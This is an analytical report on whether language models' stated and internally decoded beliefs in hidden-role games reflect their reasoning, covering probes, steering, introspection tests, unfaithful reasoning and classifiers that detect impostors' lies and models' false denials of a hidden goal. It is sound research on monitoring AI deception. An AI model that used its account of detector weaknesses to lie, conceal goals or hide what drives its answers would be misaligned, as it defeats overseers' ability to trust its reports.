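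- In repeated two-action games, the model and an opponent each choose A or B in every round, and a table gives the payoffs. The opponent's choices follow fixed probabilities that the model has to work out.
- In an enlarged version of Kuhn poker, three players each hold one card from a deck of 20 and bet for up to three rounds.
- In The Chameleon, three of the four players know a secret word and the fourth, the chameleon, does not. Each player gives a one-word clue, and then all of them vote on who the chameleon is.

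The Chameleon is a hidden-role game because only the chameleon knows who the chameleon is. A chameleon that loses the vote can still win by guessing the secret word.

Sobotka and colleagues trained their classifiers on 65% of the games, used 15% to choose the settings and tested them on the remaining 20%. They also gave the models the same game text and asked them directly about the hidden facts. For the opponent's strategy, the models wrote out probabilities. For the hidden card, the secret word and the chameleon's identity, the researchers used token probabilities.

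The decoded beliefs were more accurate than the reported ones in four of five tasks, including identifying the chameleon. The exception was the secret word, for which Sobotka and colleagues had no trained classifier. They instead compared the activations with the model's own vectors for the candidate words. This method is weaker, which probably explains the result.

They conclude that the models form accurate beliefs that their answers do not faithfully reflect. But the comparison favors the classifiers, which learned from about 760 to 2,600 games labeled with the correct answers, while the models answered without any feedback. If a model tended to name the first player too often, training would correct for that in the classifier but not in the model's answers. A fairer comparison would fit an equally simple correction to the model's answers, using the same training games.

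A classifier might do the inference itself, by combining observations that the activations merely store. Sobotka and colleagues tested for this by training a linear predictor directly on the moves and payoffs of the two-action games. This predictor estimated the opponent's strategy, which takes little more than counting moves, almost as well as the classifier trained on Llama's activations. For two harder quantities, the opponent's type and the game's equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone), the predictor did no better than chance. The classifier did much better, so Llama had evidently computed something about these quantities. The researchers ran this check only on the two-action games, so it is less certain how much of the inference about the chameleon's identity happens in the model rather than in the classifier.

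### Several steps of inference

The decoded beliefs became less accurate when the models had to combine several inferences. In this experiment the opponent was one of two types, so guessing would be right half the time.

| Steps | What the model had to work out | Accuracy of the decoded belief |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Which of two stated strategies fits the opponent's moves | Above 75% for the larger models |
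| 2 | The same, with a separate strategy for "blue" and "red" rounds | Below 65% |
| 3 | Each type's equilibrium strategy from its payoffs, then which one fits the moves | Similar or lower, in some cases near 50% |

A more flexible classifier showed the same decline, so the information had not simply moved into a form that a linear classifier misses. But the three tasks differ in kind as well as in length, which may explain some of the decline.

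Identifying an impostor can take three steps. Blue might have to remember that Green was in the laboratory, infer that Yellow's account is true, and conclude that Red's is false. A belief reached this way may be much less accurate than one based on seeing a player use a vent.

In a version of the experiment that always showed the payoffs, the models chose the best reply to the opponent's true type more often in the three-step games than in the one-step games, although the type was hardest to decode in the three-step games. Llama chose the best reply in 94% of the three-step games and Qwen3 in 86%. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that the models may have responded directly to the opponent's past moves, without forming a view of its type. A player in a hidden-role game could similarly vote well by reacting to what others say, without any belief about roles that a researcher could decode.

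### Updating on new evidence

Sobotka and colleagues also checked whether the decoded beliefs changed by the right amount when new evidence arrived. Suppose one type of opponent plays A 80% of the time and the other 40%. Seeing an A should multiply the odds of the first type by

0.80 / 0.40 = 2,

whatever the odds were before. In each round, the researchers compared the change in the logarithm of the decoded odds with the change that Bayes' rule requires. The correlation between the two shows how well the changes track the evidence. The slope of the fitted line shows their size, with 1 being correct.

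The slope for Llama's decoded beliefs was close to 1 early in the two-action games but later fell below 1, meaning the beliefs changed too little in response to new moves. The correlation fell to less than half its starting value by round 10 of these games, and by the third turn in poker and The Chameleon. The reported beliefs followed Bayes' rule less closely than the decoded ones in the early rounds and also got worse over time.

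In poker and The Chameleon, the rules don't determine how likely a player is to make a given bet or give a given clue, so the researchers used the model's own probability of doing so in each possible situation. Those results measure whether the model's beliefs are consistent with its own expectations about play, and a model could score well even if those expectations were inaccurate.

The shrinking updates might partly reflect how the model stores the evidence. Suppose its activations represent the share of rounds in which the opponent has played A. An A in round 2, after a B in round 1, raises that share from 0% to 50%. An A in round 10, after five As and four Bs, raises it only from 56% to 60%. A classifier based on this share would show smaller and smaller updates. The model might represent the number of rounds, which should make it more confident, elsewhere.

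Ilanyan and Jain found the opposite error in Llama's stated poker beliefs, which changed too much. The poker games and measures differed, so the findings may be compatible, but they suggest that researchers can't use changes in a model's decoded beliefs to predict how its stated beliefs will change.

### Acting on a decoded belief

In the two-action games, the best choice follows from the payoffs and the opponent's probabilities, so Sobotka and colleagues could calculate what a player would earn by acting on the decoded belief. Doing so would have raised the expected payoff in about 95% of games. Llama's own play achieved 34.4% of the possible improvement over random play, and acting on its decoded belief would have achieved 96.2% of the rest. For example, if random play earned 5 points a round and the best play earned 7, Llama would earn about 5.7, or about 6.95 if it acted on its decoded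 belief.

Some of this gap is probably unrelated to beliefs. The researchers drew the payoffs independently at random, and in half of such games one action is better whatever the opponent does. A model doesn't need a belief about its opponent to choose correctly in these games, so a wrong choice has some other cause. The model may have misread the payoffs or favored a letter.

The models favored the letter A. They often gave A a probability above 90% when it was the best reply to the decoded belief, but gave B a much lower probability when B was the best reply. After the researchers swapped the labels, the models still favored the letter A. Reporting results separately for games in which the best action depends on the opponent would show how much the models lose by not acting on their decoded beliefs.

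When Sobotka and colleagues wrote the decoded belief into the prompt, the models' choices changed considerably, but their payoffs did not consistently improve. Newer models may be better at acting on beliefs. For GPT-5.4 mini, the gap between stated beliefs and actions largely closed in games with two actions but reopened in games with three. The Mafia players in Karpov and colleagues' study usually voted for their own top suspects, perhaps partly because voting for a suspect takes less calculation than weighing a table of payoffs.

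### Classifiers that detect deception

When a model plays an impostor, it already knows the roles, so researchers want to know whether it represents its own statements as deceptive. To test this, Golechha and Garriga-Alonso trained linear classifiers on the activations of Microsoft's Phi-4, using the middle of its 40 layers and the last ten tokens of each example. Most of the training sets were unrelated to the game. One contained factual questions with instructions to pretend to be honest or dishonest.

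They then tested the classifiers on Among Us games with five crewmates and two impostors. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, had rated every action for lying and deception, and they treated its ratings as the truth. They measured AUROC, the chance that a classifier scores a randomly chosen deceptive action above a randomly chosen honest one. A classifier trained on a general set of contrasting examples scored 0.99 for deception and 0.94 for lying. Scores for deception stayed above 0.95 even when the classifier was given only the activations for the statement itself, not those for the reasoning before it.

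This is impressive transfer, but the deception label almost coincides with the impostor role, which the player's prompt states. Suppose, with invented numbers, that impostors take 100 actions, 95 of them deceptive, and crewmates take 250 honest ones. A classifier that recognized only the role would have an AUROC of

250/255 + 1/2 × 5/255 ≈ 0.99,

where the second term counts ties as half. If only 60 of the impostors' actions were lies, its AUROC for lying would be about 0.93. Detecting the role alone could therefore produce scores close to the reported ones. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that their classifiers might respond to signs of the role. Comparing true and false statements by the same impostor would separate the two explanations.

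A lie can also be detectable from the text alone. *AgentDecept* (2026) gave GLM-4.7-Flash transcripts of Gemini carrying out tasks, and a linear classifier on GLM's activations detected falsification with an AUROC of 0.979. Since GLM had not told any of the lies, the classifier can't have detected the speaker's awareness of lying. A high AUROC may still be of limited practical use. At a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns, the classifier caught 56.8% of the transcripts with falsification, and at 1% it caught only 18.9%.

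In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) removed the clues in the text by comparing two models that both deny having the same hidden goal. Researchers had trained only one of them to have it. With the models' reasoning removed, the transcripts of the denials had the same structure. A classifier trained on the models' activations flagged 94% of the false denials and 3% of the true ones. In a related test, classifiers distinguished a model's real hidden goal from other goals with an AUROC of up to 0.997. The wording of a denial cannot explain these results, so the activations must contain information about the speaker.

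The training data for these classifiers contain 163,016 examples of true and false statements, including games played with Golechha and Garriga-Alonso's Among Us software. The classifier in the denial test is a small neural network that combines activations from six layers. It is more powerful than a linear classifier, but it may also do more of the inference itself.

Hollinsworth and colleagues count a model as believing a statement in any of three cases:

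- the context contains clear evidence for it;
- the model asserts it once researchers remove a pressure to deny it;
- the model could not have done well on its training data without learning it.

An impostor's knowledge of its own role meets the first condition, because the prompt states the role. A classifier of this kind might therefore detect when Red misleads a researcher. It would be less useful for measuring Blue's suspicion of Red, because all three conditions concern whether a model takes a statement to be true, not whether it considers the statement 60% or 70% likely.

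### Are token probabilities closer to the internal belief?

Mirakhor views token probabilities as closer than written numbers to a player's internal estimate. This has some basis, since token probabilities come directly from the model's final vector. But they are still answers to a particular question, and they can reflect a preference for a word as well as a belief. Suppose Blue's evidence supports a 30% probability for Red, but the model's preference for the word "Yes" doubles the odds. The odds rise from 3/7 to 6/7, which gives a token probability of 46%. The preference for the letter A in Sobotka and colleagues' games shows that such effects can be large.

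Their results are also evidence against treating token probabilities as the model's internal belief. For the poker card and the chameleon's identity, the reported beliefs were token probabilities, and the classifiers extracted more accurate estimates from the activations. This evidence is not conclusive, because the classifiers had an advantage in training.

Researchers could check for a preference for "Yes" by reversing the question. If Blue assigns "Yes" a probability of 70% when asked whether Red is the impostor, it should assign "Yes" 30% when asked whether Red is a crewmate. A general preference for "Yes" would make the two probabilities add up to more than 100%.

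To test Mirakhor's claim itself, the researchers could decode a belief just before Blue votes, in a conversation that contains neither form of the question. The informative cases would be those where the two formats differ, for example with a token probability of 70% for Red and a written probability of 30%. If the decoded belief and the vote usually matched the token probability, that would support the claim. The classifier would have to be trained without answers in either format, since it would otherwise be biased toward the format it had learned from.

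### Can models report their own internal states?

A player can answer a question about Red by judging the conversation afresh, without examining its own state. Whether models can report on their own activations is a separate question, which researchers have tested by inserting something into those activations.

Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, computed a vector for a concept by recording a Claude model's activations for a word and subtracting the average for other words. Lindsey then added the vector to the model's activations in a new conversation and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials. It almost never reported an injected thought when there was none. Lindsey also asked unrelated questions whose correct answer was "no",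 to check that the injection did not simply make the model more likely to say "yes".

In another experiment, Lindsey put an out-of-place word into the model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually called the word an accident. When Lindsey also inserted the word's concept into the model's activations from before the word, the model was more likely to say it had meant the word.

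These results show a limited and unreliable ability, and newer models have since overtaken the ones tested. They also do not directly show whether a model can accurately report its beliefs about other players. A planted concept is strong and unrelated to the conversation, while Blue's suspicion of Red is a matter of degree and fits the context. A model playing Blue could therefore notice a planted concept but still misstate how much it suspects Red.

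A model's written reasoning may leave out what drove its vote. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. When the hint changed the answer to the suggested one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time.

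The figures may be too pessimistic for hidden-role games. Some of the hints were things a model might avoid mentioning, such as improperly obtained answers, whereas a crewmate has good reason to mention an alibi. The same method would work well in a game. Researchers could change something irrelevant, such as the order in which the prompt lists the players, and check whether the votes change and whether the model's reasoning ever cites the order as a reason.

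### Changing the belief directly

None of these comparisons shows whether the same internal belief produces both the answer and the vote. Researchers could find out by changing that belief inside the model.

The usual method is steering, which adds a multiple of the classifier's weights to the activations as the model runs. If the weights form the vector w, adding c × w raises the classifier's sum by c × |w|², where |w| is the length of w. This changes the decoded belief by construction, so only the model's later behavior is informative.

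Sobotka and colleagues steered their models toward a different belief about the opponent's strategy, card or secret word. The target was the models' choices in a game where the new belief was true. In the two-action games, steering moved choices closer to the target in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% expected by chance. The rate was near 50% for gpt-oss in poker and for the models in The Chameleon. Sobotka and colleagues attribute the failure in The Chameleon to their weaker method for the secret word. The decoded beliefs seem to affect play in the two-action games, though not strongly.

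A version for Among Us would start from a game saved just before the vote. Suppose Blue gives Red a 60% chance of being the impostor and Green 20%. The researchers would shift Blue's activations toward suspecting Green, then ask for its probabilities in one copy of the conversation and its vote in another.

| Stated probability for Green | Votes for Green | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rise | The altered activations affect both |
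| Rises | No change | The answer draws on something the vote does not |
| No change | Rise | The answer misses something that drives the vote |
| No change | No change | The classifier found unused information, or the change was too weak |

The researchers would need to check that a shift of the same size in a random direction has little effect, and that a shift away from suspecting Green has the opposite effect. They would also have to rule out that they had merely made the word "Green" more likely. They could ask Blue which player it would trust to guard it, since Blue should name Green less often if it really suspects Green. If ordinary evidence that raises Blue's stated probability from 20% to 50% also makes it vote for Green more often, steering that produces the same rise should increase those votes by a similar amount.

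Steering can push activations into states that never occur in normal play. A less disruptive method is to copy activations from a second version of the game that differs only in one piece of evidence, such as a witness's report of seeing Green near the body. If the copied activations change Blue's answer and vote in the original game as much as the evidence did, they probably represent the belief that the evidence produced.

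The experiment does not need to be large. If the shift raised the share of votes for Green from 30% to 50%, about 90 independent games in each condition would give an 80% chance of detecting the increase.

No one seems to have run the whole experiment in a hidden-role game yet. Sobotka and colleagues used steering in The Chameleon to target the secret word instead of the chameleon's identity, and they measured its effect on play. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso steered Llama 3.3 70B impostors using features related to honesty, including one that separated impostors from crewmates with an AUROC of 0.967. Small changes had no visible effect, and larger ones led the impostors to make false or confused statements but did not make them more honest. Gao and colleagues put their estimates for Werewolf players in the prompt, but a player can act on an estimate in its prompt without believing it.

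Outside researchers can run the experiment only on open-weight models. The five models whose stated beliefs in Among Us were best supported by the self-play data are all closed, so only OpenAI and Anthropic could run it on them.

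## What must hold before a calibrated answer is evidence about reasoning

Without access to a model's activations, researchers have to infer its beliefs from its answers and its play. Mirakhor does this in a single step: the stated beliefs are well calibrated, which allows "direct mechanism-level evaluation" of detection and deception. Written out in full, the argument needs three premises:

1. The players' answers are calibrated.
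2. The answers would probably not be calibrated unless they reflected the model's own estimate of who the impostors are.
3. That estimate guides how the model plays.

The conclusion is that the answers show how the model reasons.

The first premise holds for some models at most. The evidence for it is strongest for the five closed models whose errors in Among Us self-play were small enough to be due to chance, and weakest for the models playing Mafia that were right about half the time when they were highly confident. Even for the five closed models, the rest of the argument needs separate support.

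### From calibration to an estimate

Calibration supports the second premise only if the other ways of producing calibrated answers are less likely to succeed. Suppose a researcher starts with three equally likely explanations. The player may report the estimate it plays by, work out a new one when asked, or simply divide the number of impostors by the number of suspects. Suppose also that the first two would each produce calibrated answers 60% of the time, and counting 90% of the time. After a calibrated result, the probability that the player was counting rises from 33% to

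0.9 / (0.6 + 0.6 + 0.9) ≈ 43%.

These figures are invented, but counting is the most reliable way to be calibrated when the rules state the number of impostors. Calibration alone can therefore be evidence against the premise.

The best defense of the premise is to require resolution as well as calibration, since counting gives every suspect in a meeting the same probability. This rules out pure counting for the five closed models, whose Brier scores were better than the base rate's, although some of the inference may have come from the simulator's lie-checking. Resolution doesn't favor either of the other two explanations over the other, because a new estimate can be as informative as one the player already had.

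### From an estimate to play, and from play to reasoning

A good argument for the third premise is that the same network processes the same conversation before it answers and before it votes, so it would be surprising if its answers and votes reflected unrelated assessments of the suspects. The behavioral evidence mostly supports the premise. DeepSeek's Mafia players voted for their own top suspect 86% of the time, and in Smolin and Wilder's study, the best models' stated probabilities predicted their decisions well.

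A model can play well without the estimate a researcher assumes it uses. In Sobotka and colleagues' three-step games, Llama usually chose the best reply to an opponent, although the opponent's type was hard to decode from Llama's activations. Fine-tuning may also teach a model to state distorted probabilities while it bases its decisions on other quantities, as Yamin and colleagues point out.

If "how the model reasons" means the steps it takes, the conclusion does not follow even if all three premises are true, because different steps can produce the same estimate. Blue could reach 60% for Red because Red's alibi failed, because Green accused Red, or because Red's name came first in the prompt.

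Mirakhor's conclusion can also be read more weakly, as the claim that the answers measure a player's current estimate. Most of the "mechanism-level" measures that Mirakhor contrasts with win rates track what players believe and how discussion changes it. They require only the player's current estimate, not a record of how it arose. The argument is valid on this reading, but this conclusion is weaker than Mirakhor's statement that the answers are faithful signals of internal reasoning.

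### Two players with the same answers

Suppose two crewmates, Cyan and Lime, attend the same 100 meetings and give identical, well-calibrated answers. Cyan forms an estimate during the discussion, reports it when asked and votes for its top suspect. Lime has no estimate until a researcher asks for one, and then works one out from the transcript. It then votes out of habit for the most recently accused player.

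Calibration scores, the Brier score and resolution depend only on the stated probabilities and the true roles. These are the same for Cyan and Lime, so none of the scores can distinguish them, however many games they play.

Their votes can tell Cyan and Lime apart, but only in meetings where the latest accusation doesn't fall on the top suspect. If it falls on the top suspect in 80 of the 100 meetings, Lime votes for its own top suspect 80% of the time, not far below the rate in Mafia. In the other 20 meetings, Cyan always votes for its top suspect and Lime never does.

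Lime could even pass Yamin and colleagues' two tests. It votes more often for players it gives high probabilities, because others accuse them more. If its answers already use all the evidence, its votes add no information about the roles. Lime would look like Cyan with some randomness added. Yamin and colleagues say that passing is closer to failing to disprove a reported belief than to proving it.

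The two players are harder to separate if Lime also works out a new estimate before each vote, since its answers and votes will then usually agree. In a language model, the two may still differ physically. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, explain that information in these networks flows only from earlier tokens to later ones. If the researcher asks for the belief and the vote in two copies of a conversation, the copies share all processing up to where the text diverges. Both copies can therefore use an estimate the model formed before that point, but neither can use one formed later in the other copy.

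Shifting the estimate in the shared part should therefore change both Cyan's answer and its vote, but have little effect on Lime. The difference matters for predicting votes only when the question leads the model to weigh the evidence differently than it does when voting.

Some agents keep a written estimate, which makes the experiment easier. In *Lies We Can See* (2026), a separate language model call updates an Among Us player's suspicion scores at every step, and the scores appear in the player's prompt. Each update can move a score by at most 0.3. If Green's score is 0.2 and the player sees Green kill someone, the score can rise only to 0.5 at that step, although the kill justifies an answer of 100%. The prompt also contains a second suspicion score from another part of the program, so the player's answer could depend on one score and its vote on the other.

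Researchers could edit a written score and check whether the answer and the vote both change. This test also works on closed models because it doesn't need access to activations. It would show whether the player uses the score, though a player might follow a number in its prompt without having reached that view on its own.

An impostor's scores in this system instead track which players suspect the impostor or its teammate. If Red is an impostor, a score of 0.8 for Green in Red's memory means that Green is probably a threat to Red. It would be a mistake to read the score as a belief that Green is probably an impostor, even if the scores happened to match the players' roles.

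### Three claims and what each requires

A calibrated answer could support any of three claims.

| Claim | What must hold | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The answer is a good forecast of roles | Calibration and skill beyond common knowledge, in games like those where people will use the forecast | Poor scores in such games |
| The answer measures a state that guides action | Repeated answers agree, votes follow them and add little information about roles, changing the state changes both, and the player has no reason to misreport | Votes that follow something else |
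| The answer describes how the model reached its view | Everything the second claim requires, and the evidence the model cites is what moved its estimate | Influence from something the model does not mention |

The first claim does not require the player to have beliefs. A separate program, such as the one that calculates suspicion in GRAIL, could satisfy it. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that people can sometimes trust an AI system without examining its internals, for example if its estimates of uncertainty are robust and reliable.

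The second claim is more informative about the model but does not imply the first. As Yamin and colleagues note, a decision maker can sincerely hold miscalibrated beliefs. Suppose that over many meetings Blue gives each of 100 suspects a 90% chance of being an impostor, when only 60 are, and votes against anyone above 80%. Blue's answers have a calibration error of 0.30, but they predict all 100 votes. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite may be a real example, since its mistaken captures in Regent Chess could have come from sincerely acting on very bad estimates.

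Recalibration can make the answers worse as explanations. Replacing Blue's 90% with 60% gives a perfect forecast, but anyone who combined the new figure with Blue's 80% threshold would predict no votes. The researcher could also lower the assumed threshold, but Blue would then seem reckless instead of overconfident. Ordinary votes cannot distinguish these two explanations, but a researcher can do so by giving Blue an explicit threshold, as Smolin and Wilder did with their readers. If the instructions say to vote only above 80%, a player who believes 90% should vote and one who believes 60% should not.

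Miscalibration does count against the second claim if the error arises when the model states its estimate, not when it forms it. For example, a model may estimate a probability of 60% but write 90% because it favors certain round numbers. Its votes and its answers to differently worded questions would then be more consistent with 60% than with 90%.

A single probability cannot support the third claim because it doesn't describe any reasoning steps. Testing that claim requires the model to cite its evidence and the researcher to change that evidence. Suppose Blue gives a 60% probability that Red is the impostor and cites White's report of seeing Red near the body. If the probability falls to 30% when the researcher removes the report, Blue's explanation has some support. The explanation is incomplete if something Blue never mentions also changes the answer, as unmentioned hints did in Chen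 and colleagues' experiments.

### Belief as what predicts behavior

So far, this report has used "belief" to mean an estimate that guides action. Philosophers disagree about whether guiding action is enough to make an estimate a belief, and whether the estimate has to exist inside the model in a particular form.

Interpretationists define beliefs by how well they predict behavior. In the version that Smolin and Wilder take from Goldstein and Lederman's *What does ChatGPT want?* (2025), a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if assuming that it has them and is rational makes its actions predictable enough. Lederman and Mahowald's *Bibliotechnism, the Novel Reference Problem, and the Attitudes of LLMs* (2024) had already applied interpretationism to language models.

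An interpretationist treats Blue's calibrated 70% suspicion of Red as one more action to predict. It counts as a sign of belief if the same belief also explains Blue's votes and accusations, and perhaps why Blue avoids being alone with Red. Calibration matters little to this test, because a rational player can be badly misled and so give poorly calibrated answers.

Treating Lime as a rational player with the beliefs it states predicts the wrong vote in 20 of 100 meetings. Interpretationism sets no threshold for accuracy, so it is unclear whether 80% is good enough. But if Lime works out a new estimate each time and always behaves as Cyan would, then under interpretationism it has the same beliefs as Cyan, whatever happens inside it. This makes the view convenient for researchers who study closed models.

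One objection is that the definition is too broad. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) notes that some versions of pure interpretationism may imply that thermometers have beliefs. Similarly, a short program that adds up suspicion points and votes for the player with the highest total would believe that player is guilty. "Supplemented" interpretationism avoids this by adding background conditions, but a calibrated answer may not show that a model meets them. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) accordingly examines both internal representations and dispositions to act, and argues that language models satisfy key conditions from several theories of representation.

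### Belief as an internal representation

Herrmann and Levinstein look for belief inside the model, because its behavior is limited compared with a person's but researchers can inspect its internals in full. They propose four standards, which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree. For a player's suspicion of Red, they would require roughly the following:

- **Accuracy:** the representation is mostly right about things the player should know, such as who is still alive.
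- **Coherence:** a 70% belief that Red is an impostor goes with a 30% belief that Red is a crewmate, and rewording the claim makes no difference.
- **Uniformity:** the same method of decoding works for Red and Green, and for alibis as well as sightings.
- **Use:** the model relies on the representation when it speaks and votes.

Calibration appears only in a footnote, as a possible addition to the list. It would be tested on claims the model could not know, such as whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars. Hidden roles are also unknowable before anyone has seen any evidence, and the right answer is then the base rate. So a calibrated answer proves little by these standards, which also apply to whatever produced the answer, not to the answer itself.

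Herrmann and Levinstein ask for more than accuracy because of how an existing method of decoding beliefs performed when they tested it on common facts. Its accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% once the data included negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France". The method had evidently found something that merely coincided with truth in the original examples. A classifier of hidden roles also needs to be tested on negated claims, such as "Red is not the impostor".

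Accuracy is a less suitable standard for beliefs in hidden-role games than for general knowledge. Herrmann and Levinstein considered asking whether beliefs are reasonable instead of true, but rejected this because reasonableness is harder to test and true beliefs better explain success. However, a crewmate who believes a good lie is reasonable but wrong, and researchers who study deception need to identify such beliefs. They can do so when the correct response to the evidence can be calculated, as in poker.

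Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, object that methods based on internal states are too fragile, and argue that interpretation should start from behavior. This disagreement may matter less for experiments than for definitions, because changing an internal estimate and seeing whether the vote changes tests both the use standard and how well the supposed belief predicts behavior.

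### Doubts about attributing belief

Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, is more skeptical. In his view, to ask a bare language model a question is to ask which words are likely to come next in a text. He distinguishes the bare model from the larger system that contains it, such as a chatbot. On this account, Blue's 70% is a likely continuation of a transcript about a murder on a spaceship. It could still be well calibrated, since a good continuation might depend on who is guilty, but calibration would not show that the model believes anything.

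Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses a system's goal with its way of achieving it. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, yet people track the truth in some domains because doing so helps them leave descendants. A model trained to predict text might likewise represent what is true because that improves its predictions. The reply shows that a model could have beliefs, but it doesn't show that any particular answer expresses one. Shanahan's distinction also suggests looking at the whole agent in a hidden-role game, including the program that stores its notes and carries out its votes.

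The word "belief" may confuse more than it helps. In *A decision theorist walks into a seminar* (2026), a short dialogue, an audience member objects to the word, and the speaker answers that people's stated beliefs also depend on how researchers ask for them. Chalmers uses "quasi-beliefs" instead in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*. The forecast and the guide to action in the table above don't depend on the word. Someone who rejects it can still ask whether the model's stated probability predicts roles, and whether changing the internal state behind that probability changes the vote.

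### Whose belief it is

In self-play, a belief has to belong to something tied to a particular conversation, not to the model as a whole. The same weights play Red, who knows that Red is the impostor, and Blue, who may give Red only a one-third chance of being the impostor. "Llama believes that Red is the impostor" is therefore true of one player and false of another.

Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, consider three candidates for the mind associated with a language model: roughly, the model as it runs in one conversation, a persona within that conversation, and a persona that the model can adopt in many conversations. Chalmers favors a virtual entity tied to the memory of a conversation.

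When researchers copy a conversation to ask the model a question, one branch answers and the other votes, so the belief could belong to either branch. Smolin and Wilder's experiment with separate lines of reasoning shows that the branches can disagree.

Role-play adds a character, and Keeling and Street (2026) argue in *What's it like to be a chat?* that characters can have beliefs of their own. In their example, the polite Roberta plays a Ruthless Queen in Dungeons and Dragons, and anyone who predicted the Queen's actions from Roberta's personality would be wrong. They argue that attributing separate beliefs to the Queen is justified because it makes the game predictable. Jonathan Birch objects that a chatbot character's continuity is an illusion because different computers may process different turns. Keeling and Street reply that identical copies of a model, given the same conversation,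 carry on the same character.

A model playing an impostor must track both what it knows and what the innocent crewmate it pretends to be would believe. Suppose Red is the impostor and knows that Green is innocent, but pretends to suspect Green. The pretended belief predicts only what Red says, while Red's actual knowledge also predicts whom Red kills. If Red tells a researcher that Green is 60% likely to be the impostor, the answer may accurately report the pretended crewmate's belief but misreport Red's own.

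The problem is smaller for an ordinary crewmate, because the model and the character usually have the same task, but it returns if the prompt asks for a particular personality. A model told to play a gullible villager might recognize a lie but answer and vote as a villager who believed it. The answer would then measure something that guides the model's play, but would understate what the model had worked out.

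### Measuring deception by the fall in suspicion

Mirakhor's deceptive efficacy is a useful case for applying these conditions. It measures the average fall in crewmates' stated suspicion of an impostor over a meeting. It does not use the speakers' own stated beliefs, so it does not require impostors to be candid. It also requires no philosophical theory of belief and no account of how the listeners reason.

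The measure does not require calibrated answers either. If Blue overstates its suspicion of Red by ten percentage points both before and after the discussion, the error cancels. But uneven errors do not cancel. Suppose Blue's real suspicion falls from 50% to 40% and Green's rises from 10% to 15%, an average fall of 2.5 points. If Blue reports a fall from 50% to 45% and Green reports a rise from 10% to 25%, suspicion seems to rise by 5 points on average, although each player's answers move in the right direction. The measure therefore needs answers whose errors are similar across the scale and do not change during the meeting.

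It also needs the second claim, at least if deception is supposed to affect the game. Red could lower Lime's stated suspicion from 60% to 30%, and Lime could still vote against Red because Red was the last player accused. Red would then have changed Lime's answer to a researcher's question without improving its own chances in the game.

Individual results need repeated answers. If each answer varies with a standard deviation of 0.10, as in Yamin and colleagues' medical tasks, the change averaged over three listeners will vary by about

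0.10 × √2 / √3 ≈ 0.08

through noise alone. A fall of five points in one meeting would therefore mean little. Averages over many meetings are more reliable but can hide individual successes. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, Mirakhor reports a mean of −0.005 and a standard deviation of 0.150 over 311 observations. If the changes are roughly symmetric, suspicion of the impostor fell in nearly half of them. Some of those falls were probably noise, but the average cannot rule out successful deception in individual meetings.

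The most important requirement is a comparison with the same meeting without the lie, since suspicion can rise even when a lie works. If suspicion of Red rises from 33% to 40% after Red gives a false alibi, but would have reached 55% had Red said something true and uninformative, the lie lowered it by 15 points. Replaying the meeting with Red silent would be a poorer comparison, because a player who refuses to speak may look guilty. With a standard deviation of 15 points, detecting a five-point difference between the lie and the uninformative truth would take about 140 independent meetings of each kind. Replaying the same saved meetings both ways could reduce that number.

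The researcher also has to know that a lie caused the change, since other players' statements or the simulator's marking of some claims as confirmed could also have caused it. In Mirakhor's games, only 54.6% of impostors' statements contained a deceptive alibi, and only 17.8% did without the filter on speeches. The simulator also supplies alibis and a choice of lies, so a lie's success is partly due to the simulator.

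Some deception happens before the first question. An impostor who fakes tasks convincingly may enter the meeting with only 5% suspicion and can lower it by at most 5 points, while one who enters with 50% can lower it by up to 50. A fair comparison of impostors must therefore account for their starting suspicion and separately measure what they achieve on the map.

Calibration becomes necessary if researchers replace the replayed meeting with a theoretical baseline. They could calculate how much a coherent crewmate's suspicion of the real impostor should have risen and treat any shortfall as deception. They would then be taking the stated probabilities literally, so the answers from before the discussion would have to be calibrated too. Mirakhor's calibration test left those answers out.
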